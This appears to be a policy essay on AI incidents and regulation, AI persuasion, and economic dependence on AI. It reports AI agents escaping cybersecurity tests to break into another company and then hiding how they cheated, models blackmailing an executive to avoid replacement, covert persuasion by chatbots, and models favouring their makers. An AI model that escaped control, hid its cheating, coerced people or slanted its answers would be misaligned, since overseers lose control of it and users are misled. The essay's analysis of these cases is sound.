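On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant released little radiation, and no one died immediately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, already had the power to respond. It paused new operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency planning. Congress was more cautious, and in November the House rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits.

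American utilities ordered no more reactors for about three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed. New safety rules after the accident raised the cost of reactors still under construction. The accident probably sped up a decline that was well under way, much as Germany's quick retreat from nuclear power after Fukushima built on decades of opposition.

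### Sandy Hook

A gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, on December 14, 2012. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, wrote a compromise extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. On April 17, 2013, it received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

The proposal was ready and the event had horrified the country, but the opponents were unusually strong. The National Rifle Association had millions of members, many of whom would judge a legislator on guns alone. Pew found in 2013 that people who put gun rights first were far more likely than people who put gun control first to have donated to a group working on the issue. Opponents could also argue that the bill wouldn't have prevented the shooting, because the gunman's mother had bought the guns legally. Gallup found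 that support for stricter gun laws in general fell from 58% just after the shooting to 49% the next autumn.

Some states acted quickly. New York passed a gun law within five weeks and Connecticut within four months. But disasters don't always push policy in the same direction. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) that Republican-controlled state legislatures passed more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting.

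| | Thalidomide | Three Mile Island | Sandy Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from event to decision | 87 days from the news report to the law | Weeks to the first orders, 14 months to the main safety plan | 124 days to defeat in the Senate |
| Ready proposal | Kefauver's drug bill | None needed for the regulator to act | Background checks |
| Organised opponents | Drug companies, relieved of the patent provisions | An industry already losing orders | The NRA and its members |
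| Clear culprit | A drug and the companies selling it | Operators, designers and regulators shared the blame | The gunman, who was dead |

A ready proposal seems to have been necessary for a quick law, but Sandy Hook shows that it isn't enough. The strength of the opposition probably made the biggest difference. A clear culprit helped because legislators could then regulate a company or a product without seeming to punish ordinary people. Three cases can't establish a rule, and opposition to the drug law that followed thalidomide was weaker partly because Kefauver's allies dropped the provisions the companies most wanted to stop.

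### The AI incidents of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, and Meta and Google had confirmed their own incidents by September. All of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and they were closer to warnings than to disasters. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered its public models or datasets, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

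Legislators responded within days because they already had drafts. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced a bill requiring the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The posted draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. This fits Kingdon's account, in which people develop solutions before the problem they are later applied to gets attention.

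Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, also from that day, would require independent audits and prompt reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But in mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

The subject became more urgent that month, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of putting competition ahead of safety. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol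 Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. That bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control.

The people who controlled the agenda were unconvinced. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

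The government moved much faster when, as at Three Mile Island, officials already had the authority to act without waiting for Congress. On June 12, before the Hugging Face breach, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

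OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face breach and promised stronger protections around training and testing. A legal advocacy group sued the company, asking a California court to bar it and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at the Senate hearing on September 30.

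### What the incidents did to public opinion

AI became a higher priority for the public in the autumn of 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the share of people who chose AI as one of the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, at 61%.

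Most of that rise came after August, weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The breach alone probably had less effect than the later incidents and the politicians and insiders who kept talking about them, which would fit Birkland's findings. The election campaign may also have contributed, and the poll can't separate these causes.

People's views of AI changed less than the priority they gave it. Support for more regulation rose six points between December and October, to 66%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. But 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked what companies should do about powerful systems, 30% said companies should stop until somebody could evaluate the systems'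 safety, and another 47% said they should slow down.

In Kingdon's terms, the incidents supplied a problem and several legislators had proposals, but political conditions weren't favourable. The midterms changed some of those conditions. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post on November 18, and he wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive in January. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

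### Would a larger warning bring regulation in time?

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. At the September hearing, he told the senators, "These are our warning shots," and said people might be less lucky next time. A more hopeful view is that a larger incident, such as an AI system shutting down several hospitals, would finally lead to binding rules while people could still control AI.

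Several of the conditions that helped the 1962 drug law pass also hold for AI. Legislators have bills ready, and an incident could often be traced to one of a few companies, whose leaders most Americans already distrust. The industry has plenty of money but no mass membership like the NRA's. Navigator Research found that even among frequent users of AI, 62% want more regulation. A senator who voted for safety tests after a disaster would have to worry about hostile advertisements, but probably not about millions of angry users.

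However, people may not agree on what an incident means. They could reasonably see the Hugging Face breach as models escaping human control or as a badly run hacking test. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 essay that even catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it, because colleagues could explain the behaviour away and the company would still fear its competitors. If a criminal had used the model, many people would blame the criminal. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

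A gradual loss of control might produce no focusing event, and some incidents, which are much easier to hide than an oil spill, may stay secret. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the hearing that companies may never report many of them. A witness testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the tests.

Small incidents could also make people less alarmed by later ones. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it expected such attacks "to become more commonplace". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can get used to warning signs. NASA engineers repeatedly found damage to seals on the space shuttle's rocket boosters, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts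 died. Legislators could similarly conclude from a string of break-ins that cause little damage that such incidents are survivable. They could also conclude the opposite, and the rise in AI's priority during 2026 is some evidence that the public, at least, hasn't become used to them yet.

A law passed in a hurry may miss the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. An identical breach wouldn't seem to trigger the bill's emergency powers, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models got out, but a shutdown order shouldn't have to depend on that argument. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that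 earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read strictly, it could leave out an unreleased model, or a new one in its first months on sale. Congress could fix these gaps if it took the time, but it might lose the chance to pass a law by waiting.

A frightened public might even support faster AI development. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 alarmed Americans, and Congress created NASA within ten months to help the country catch up. If a foreign AI system caused the first serious disaster, many legislators would probably want more powerful American systems for defence. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the September hearing that China wouldn't pause if the United States did.

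Even a good law could come too late. Suppose Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act as quickly as it passed the drug law in 1962, and officials met the bill's 90-day deadline for writing rules. Companies would then have to maintain a working shutdown capability starting about six months after the disaster. That would be fast for Congress, but Hobbhahn told senators that leading companies could fully automate AI research within two years, which might make systems improve much faster. A disaster large enough to win over Trump or the Republican leaders in Congress might also involve a system that its developer could no longer shut down, in which case a legal duty to keep an off switch would be of little use.

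## Can AI persuasion neutralize a public backlash?

AI chatbots can change people's political views in a single conversation, but they probably can't persuade a public that wants AI regulated to change its mind. The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot that argued with them. When researchers hid the arguments in ordinary chatbot use for eight weeks in 2026, opinions barely changed. AI could weaken a backlash more easily by misleading officials about what the public wants, or by rallying users who already like the product.

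### Three different threats

People who worry about AI persuasion can mean different things. A company or lobby group could use AI to campaign against regulation, as it now uses television. A company that runs a popular chatbot could slant what the chatbot tells users about AI, perhaps without meaning to. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could try to talk people out of restricting it.

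Researchers have tested campaign-style persuasion on more than 100,000 people. They have also shown that some chatbots favour their makers, but not that this bias changes what users think about AI. The only evidence about a misaligned system trying to sway the public comes from laboratory tests of related behaviour.

No published experiment seems to have focused on AI regulation, although a few of the hundreds of issues in the largest study may have concerned it. Any conclusion about AI policy is therefore an inference from experiments on other subjects, such as immigration, the minimum wage and presidential candidates.

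### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement, had them talk to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and asked again. Conversation changed views more than a 200-word written message did, by 41% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% with its larger GPT-4.5. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added much more, as did extra training in persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

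Chatbots were less persuasive when they argued for American presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

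*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the same researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the effects again reached double digits. Few Americans had thought much about psychedelics, whereas most had made up their minds about Trump long before. AI regulation is probably closer to the psychedelics question, since many people's views on it are still unsettled.

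Newer models are more persuasive than campaign advertisements, at least in surveys. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies. On immigration, a conversation raised support for the chatbot's position by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Advice to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's persuasiveness. Companies have released more capable models since then, so these figures may be too low for late 2026.

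Changing people's minds is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their own names and email addresses. The models and instructions that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

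| Study | People | Immediate effect | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy views | 76,977 in the UK | 41% to 52% more than written text | 36% to 42% of it remained (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | 1.5 to 3.9 points among opponents in the US, about 10 elsewhere | About a third remained in the US |
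| Chen and colleagues, newer models | 19,145 in the US | 12 to 19 percentage points in the second experiment, depending on the model | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 in the UK | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed | – |

### Why these experiments may overstate AI's influence

The researchers paid people to take part, so these experiments don't test the hardest part of political persuasion, which is getting anyone to listen. Participants also heard only one side, whereas in a real campaign someone who had just talked to a chatbot might soon afterward see an opposing advertisement or argue about the issue with a relative.

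Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had already shown how little effect persuasion can have outside a survey. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), they reviewed 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters months before an election, but the effect wore off. They did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Their result may therefore understate how much persuasion can change views on AI policy, because many voters don't yet know where the parties stand on it.

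People also resist persuasion when they suspect a motive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that developers and others can instruct chatbots to persuade and to present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about half. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics if they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that argued against regulating chatbots would have an obvious motive. But suspicion doesn't stop persuasion altogether. Many people in the election experiments changed their views even though, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they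 knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of getting people's attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots using older models changed views about as much as videos of human advocates. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and about $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations. They tried three ways of recruiting people and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements.

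That comparison depends on assumptions that favour the chatbot. The researchers assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that video advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, video advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

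It was also hard to get people to talk to the chatbots. Even when the researchers offered a dollar for a conversation, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the offer sent two or more messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing this offer to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes and, at their prices, cost roughly $4 million. An AI super PAC could easily afford that, so the main constraint is attention rather than money.

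### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company with its own chatbot wouldn't have to pay to reach people, because its users already talk to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such a company could change its users' opinions without them noticing. They built a service similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

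In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject briefly, and only when it was relevant to the conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, the 632 people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

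Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the covert arguments, a change too small to distinguish from no effect.

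The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, while a covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up survey, so they don't know how long either effect lasted. But if the effect of the open conversation faded as GPT-4o's did in the British study, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

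Basic income didn't come up often. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for all three groups to create more openings. By the end, 40% of the covert group had still not encountered the subject, and the chatbot had raised it in only 3.4% of their conversations.

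More exposure might not have helped much. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably a weak form of persuasion. The covert remarks typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

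People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed its views harder would presumably change more minds, but it would also risk losing more customers.

This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion, but it covers only one issue and one fairly restrained method. A company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only giving it instructions, or feed it slanted sources, and could do so for years. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Such an effect would matter much less to overall opinion on AI, because the majority who think AI is developing too fast is far too large for a one-point shift to overturn.

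### Chatbots that favour their makers

Some companies' chatbots already slant what they tell users, at least about the companies themselves. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. It measured how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker, adjusting for how those models treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, those of the Chinese company DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism.

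For one question, Finke and Casper showed a DeepSeek model a news story in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. They asked the model to commit to an answer on whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It answered no, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose this example because the answer was especially favourable, so it isn't typical.

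The bias can be hard for users to see. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to prove a bubble and burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no such bias on this question. Finke and Casper found only a small bias in OpenAI's models, but they used different questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

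Neither study tested whether the slanted answers changed anyone's opinion. Both also looked for differences between companies, so they would miss a bias that all the companies' chatbots shared equally, such as coolness towards AI regulation. A model can be made sceptical of AI laws, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses one to test methods for finding hidden behaviour.

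Crude attempts are easier to catch. In May 2025 Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed almost at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect subtler changes by regularly asking chatbots the same questions. Competition should help too, because the big developers disagree about regulation and have an incentive to expose a rival.

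### An AI system protecting itself

No AI system is known to have tried to turn the public against regulation for its own reasons. The closest evidence comes from tests such as Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies. In one test, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no similar case in real use.

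A misaligned system may be more likely to try something like blackmailing one executive than changing public opinion, because to stay in use it would mainly need to influence the few people who could shut it down. Experiments on voters provide little evidence about whether it could manipulate an engineer who talks to it all day or an official who relies on its advice.

Finke and Casper list self-protection as one possible reason models defend their makers, but they can't tell it apart from deliberate or accidental choices by the company. Betley and colleagues suggest that models with pro-AI values could make people less careful about safety, but they didn't test this. If such a model tried to influence voters through ordinary conversations, it would get as few chances to persuade them as the chatbot in the field experiment did. It might do better by running many fake social media accounts.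 None of these experiments measured whether AI persuasion leaves the public more divided, as Kokotajlo feared.

### Weakening a backlash without changing minds

Officials respond to what they think the public wants, so a company could try to mislead officials about public opinion instead of changing it. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a college student who opposed repeal had submitted another 7.7 million.

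Many of those comments repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot. Language models can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who read a sample couldn't reliably tell them from real ones.

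Legislators can be fooled as well. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to state legislators, some written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. The response rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower.

Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count them, and the Federal Communications Commission had planned to repeal net neutrality anyway. But fake comments can bury real ones, and officials who have been fooled by them may ignore genuine anger later. AI policy is an easy target because relatively few people comment on it. The White House received just over 10,000 comments when it asked for ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan, and one person with a language model could now double that number in a day.

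AI-made advertisements probably matter less. In October 2025, early in the midterm campaign, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer speaking words that Schumer had said to a reporter off camera. AI makes such videos very cheap to produce, but campaigns spend most of their advertising money on showing advertisements, not making them. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found in 59 experiments, published in 2020, that political advertisements had small effects regardless of message or sender. Fake videos might do more harm by making people doubt real ones. After an AI disaster, a company could claim that damaging footage was fake, and a disputed event is less likely to lead to a law.

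People can also become emotionally attached to a chatbot and resent anyone who takes it away. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. After many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. In 2023 users of Replika, a companion app, were similarly distressed when its maker removed erotic role-play, and the company restored it for existing users.

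People who are attached to their AI companions could give the AI industry the mass base of supporters it lacks. Even those who want AI companies regulated may fight a rule that would shut down their own companion.

Companies have mobilised their users against governments before, with mixed results. In July 2015 Uber added a feature to its New York app that showed long waits under a proposed limit on its growth and let users email the city. The city dropped the limit within a week. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. They overwhelmed the phone lines, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day. A chatbot could go further by discussing a user's objections with her and drafting the letter. The petition experiments suggest that this works best on people who already agree.

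### Both sides can use the same tools

Supporters of AI regulation can use chatbots too, and may have more to gain from them. Most Americans already support regulation, but few act or vote on it. In the petition experiments, the effects were largest among people who sympathised with a cause but hadn't yet acted. Signing a petition is much easier than changing one's vote, so the effect on elections would surely be smaller.

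Campaigners don't need a large budget or a leading company's help either. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model generate at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. An advocacy group could do the same, although it would still have to get people to talk to the model.

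Only the companies can change the chatbots that people already use every day, or send a message to every user at once. This gives them an advantage, but covert persuasion achieved little in the field experiment, and an open campaign would give regulators and opponents something to attack.

If both sides used AI equally well and their efforts cancelled out, the law would stay as it is. That would suit companies that want no new rules, but not the donors who want Congress to override state laws.

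## Would economic dependence on AI weaken voters' power?

Economic dependence on AI could weaken voters in two ways. Governments might stop needing citizens' work and taxes, leaving citizens with less bargaining power. Voters might also keep all their power but hesitate to use it against AI, because their pensions, jobs and public services depended on it. Most of the evidence for a loss of bargaining power comes from oil states, and little of it applies to established democracies. Reluctance looks like the nearer problem, since it requires only an industry that many people depend on for their living.

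### How citizens could lose bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that elections are only part of the reason states look after their citizens. A state also needs people to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and most must do so willingly, because no government can coerce everybody all the time. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

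AI could remove these needs one at a time. If AI systems did most of the work, the state would get most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and would have less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not refuse, and AI surveillance could identify the organisers before the crowd gathered. Judges and officials now use their own judgement in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted more of the law, it could become too complicated for people to follow.

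Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the laws and carry them out. A government that ignored its voters would also risk less than one does today, since a general strike by people whose work it didn't need would do little damage.

Research on the origins of democracy gives this argument some support. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews that research and finds that elites often shared power because they needed something from ordinary people. Most European countries, for example, passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed large armies. But the conditions that create a democracy may differ from those that sustain it, and von Knebel treats them separately. For example, Americans kept the vote after the United States ended conscription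 in 1973.

### How one loss could lead to another

Voters could try to protect themselves by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, at a time when the state needed them less. Someone who can still earn a wage can recover from losing her savings, but someone who lives entirely on a government payment has to hope that the government keeps paying it.

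Cultural changes could make political ones harder to resist, since people who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may be less willing to restrict it. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, then earn more under the looser rules that result. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes a similar loop, in which inequality gives the rich more political influence, which weakens democracy and makes it less able to reduce inequality.

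The connections between the economy, culture and the state could also work in people's favour. Voters who still have power can pass laws that protect their incomes, and secure incomes make it easier to stay politically active. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that these systems won't automatically correct one another, but they don't show that a decline in one will usually spread to the others.

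### What oil states show

The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from a source such as oil that needs few workers. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He considered several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their money. It can also buy support through public spending, or pay for a larger security force.

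In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo challenged this result with data going back to 1800. They argued that earlier studies compared countries that differed in too many other ways, and that oil might look harmful because countries with weak institutions come to rely on it. When they followed each country over time, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

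Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on foreign companies. Until then, a few international companies had kept most of the profits.

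If AI follows the same pattern, which is an inference, the danger to voters would grow once governments themselves depended on AI income. Private companies now receive most of that income, as the oil companies once did. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that legislators should pass such a tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The tax would help replace lost wages, but it would also make the state more like an oil government. The paper also says that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Gulf governments spend heavily on their citizens, who are fairly well off but can't vote their rulers out. A state that depended on AI income might treat its citizens the same way.

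Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less certain. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive, but studies of democracies disagree. Some find that oil stabilizes democracies, others find no effect, and others find that it can contribute to their collapse in poorer countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the question.

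Norway is the best-known success. It had a parliamentary government by 1884 and votes for all adults by 1913, decades before it found its first large oil field in 1969. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural resources curse or blessing*, lists it among the resource-rich economies that did well. Democracy didn't have to come first everywhere. Indonesia and Mexico were already major oil producers when they democratised, as Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Venezuela was a democracy with oil money for decades, but its democracy was lost under Hugo Chávez and his successor.

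Norway's experience with oil suggests that strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from people's work. But oil never replaced Norwegian workers. Norwegians still staff the hospitals, teach in the schools and pay high taxes, so their government still needs them. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when most of its adults are economically unnecessary.

Oil money can also weaken elections without ending them. Ross cites studies of the United States, Brazil and Argentina in which windfalls from oil or similar sources helped elected local officials stay in office longer, perhaps because they had more money to spend on voters.

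### Why voters might not want a halt

Voters can also have full power over AI and choose not to use it. Suppose a country considers switching off its AI systems for a year because experts fear losing control of them. The cost depends on how much of the country's income relies on AI and how much of that people could produce without it:

cost of a one-year halt = *d* × (1 − *s*)

Here *d* is the share of national income that depends on AI, and *s* is the share of that income people could replace within the year. The numbers below are invented, and the last column spreads the loss evenly across households with an income of $80,000.

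| Income that depends on AI (*d*) | Share people could replace (*s*) | Cost to the country | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | $160 |
| 10% | 70% | 3% | $2,400 |
| 30% | 40% | 18% | $14,400 |
| 60% | 10% | 54% | $43,200 |

Dependence grows thirtyfold from the first row to the last, but the cost of a halt grows 270-fold, because people also become less able to do without AI. A firm that adopted AI last year can rehire the staff it laid off, but ten years later they have retired and nobody has trained to replace them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people could gradually lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can start to disappear even before AI can do a job, because young people won't spend years training for work they expect AI to take over.

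A voter who would give up $5,000 to reduce the danger would support a halt in the first two rows and oppose it in the last two. Her right to vote and her opinion of AI are the same in every row. In the last two, a pollster might still find that she wants AI under human control, but she would vote against a candidate who promised to switch it off.

The example overstates the losses from narrower measures. If the country banned training more capable models, it would lose the investment and the expected improvements, which is much less than the loss shown in the table. Safety tests and audits would cost even less. Rising dependence therefore makes withdrawing AI harder than regulating it.

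### Industries that were too important to fail

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses can discourage a policy without lobbying against it. If they expect the policy to hurt them, they invest less and hire fewer people, and officials who fear a recession back down.

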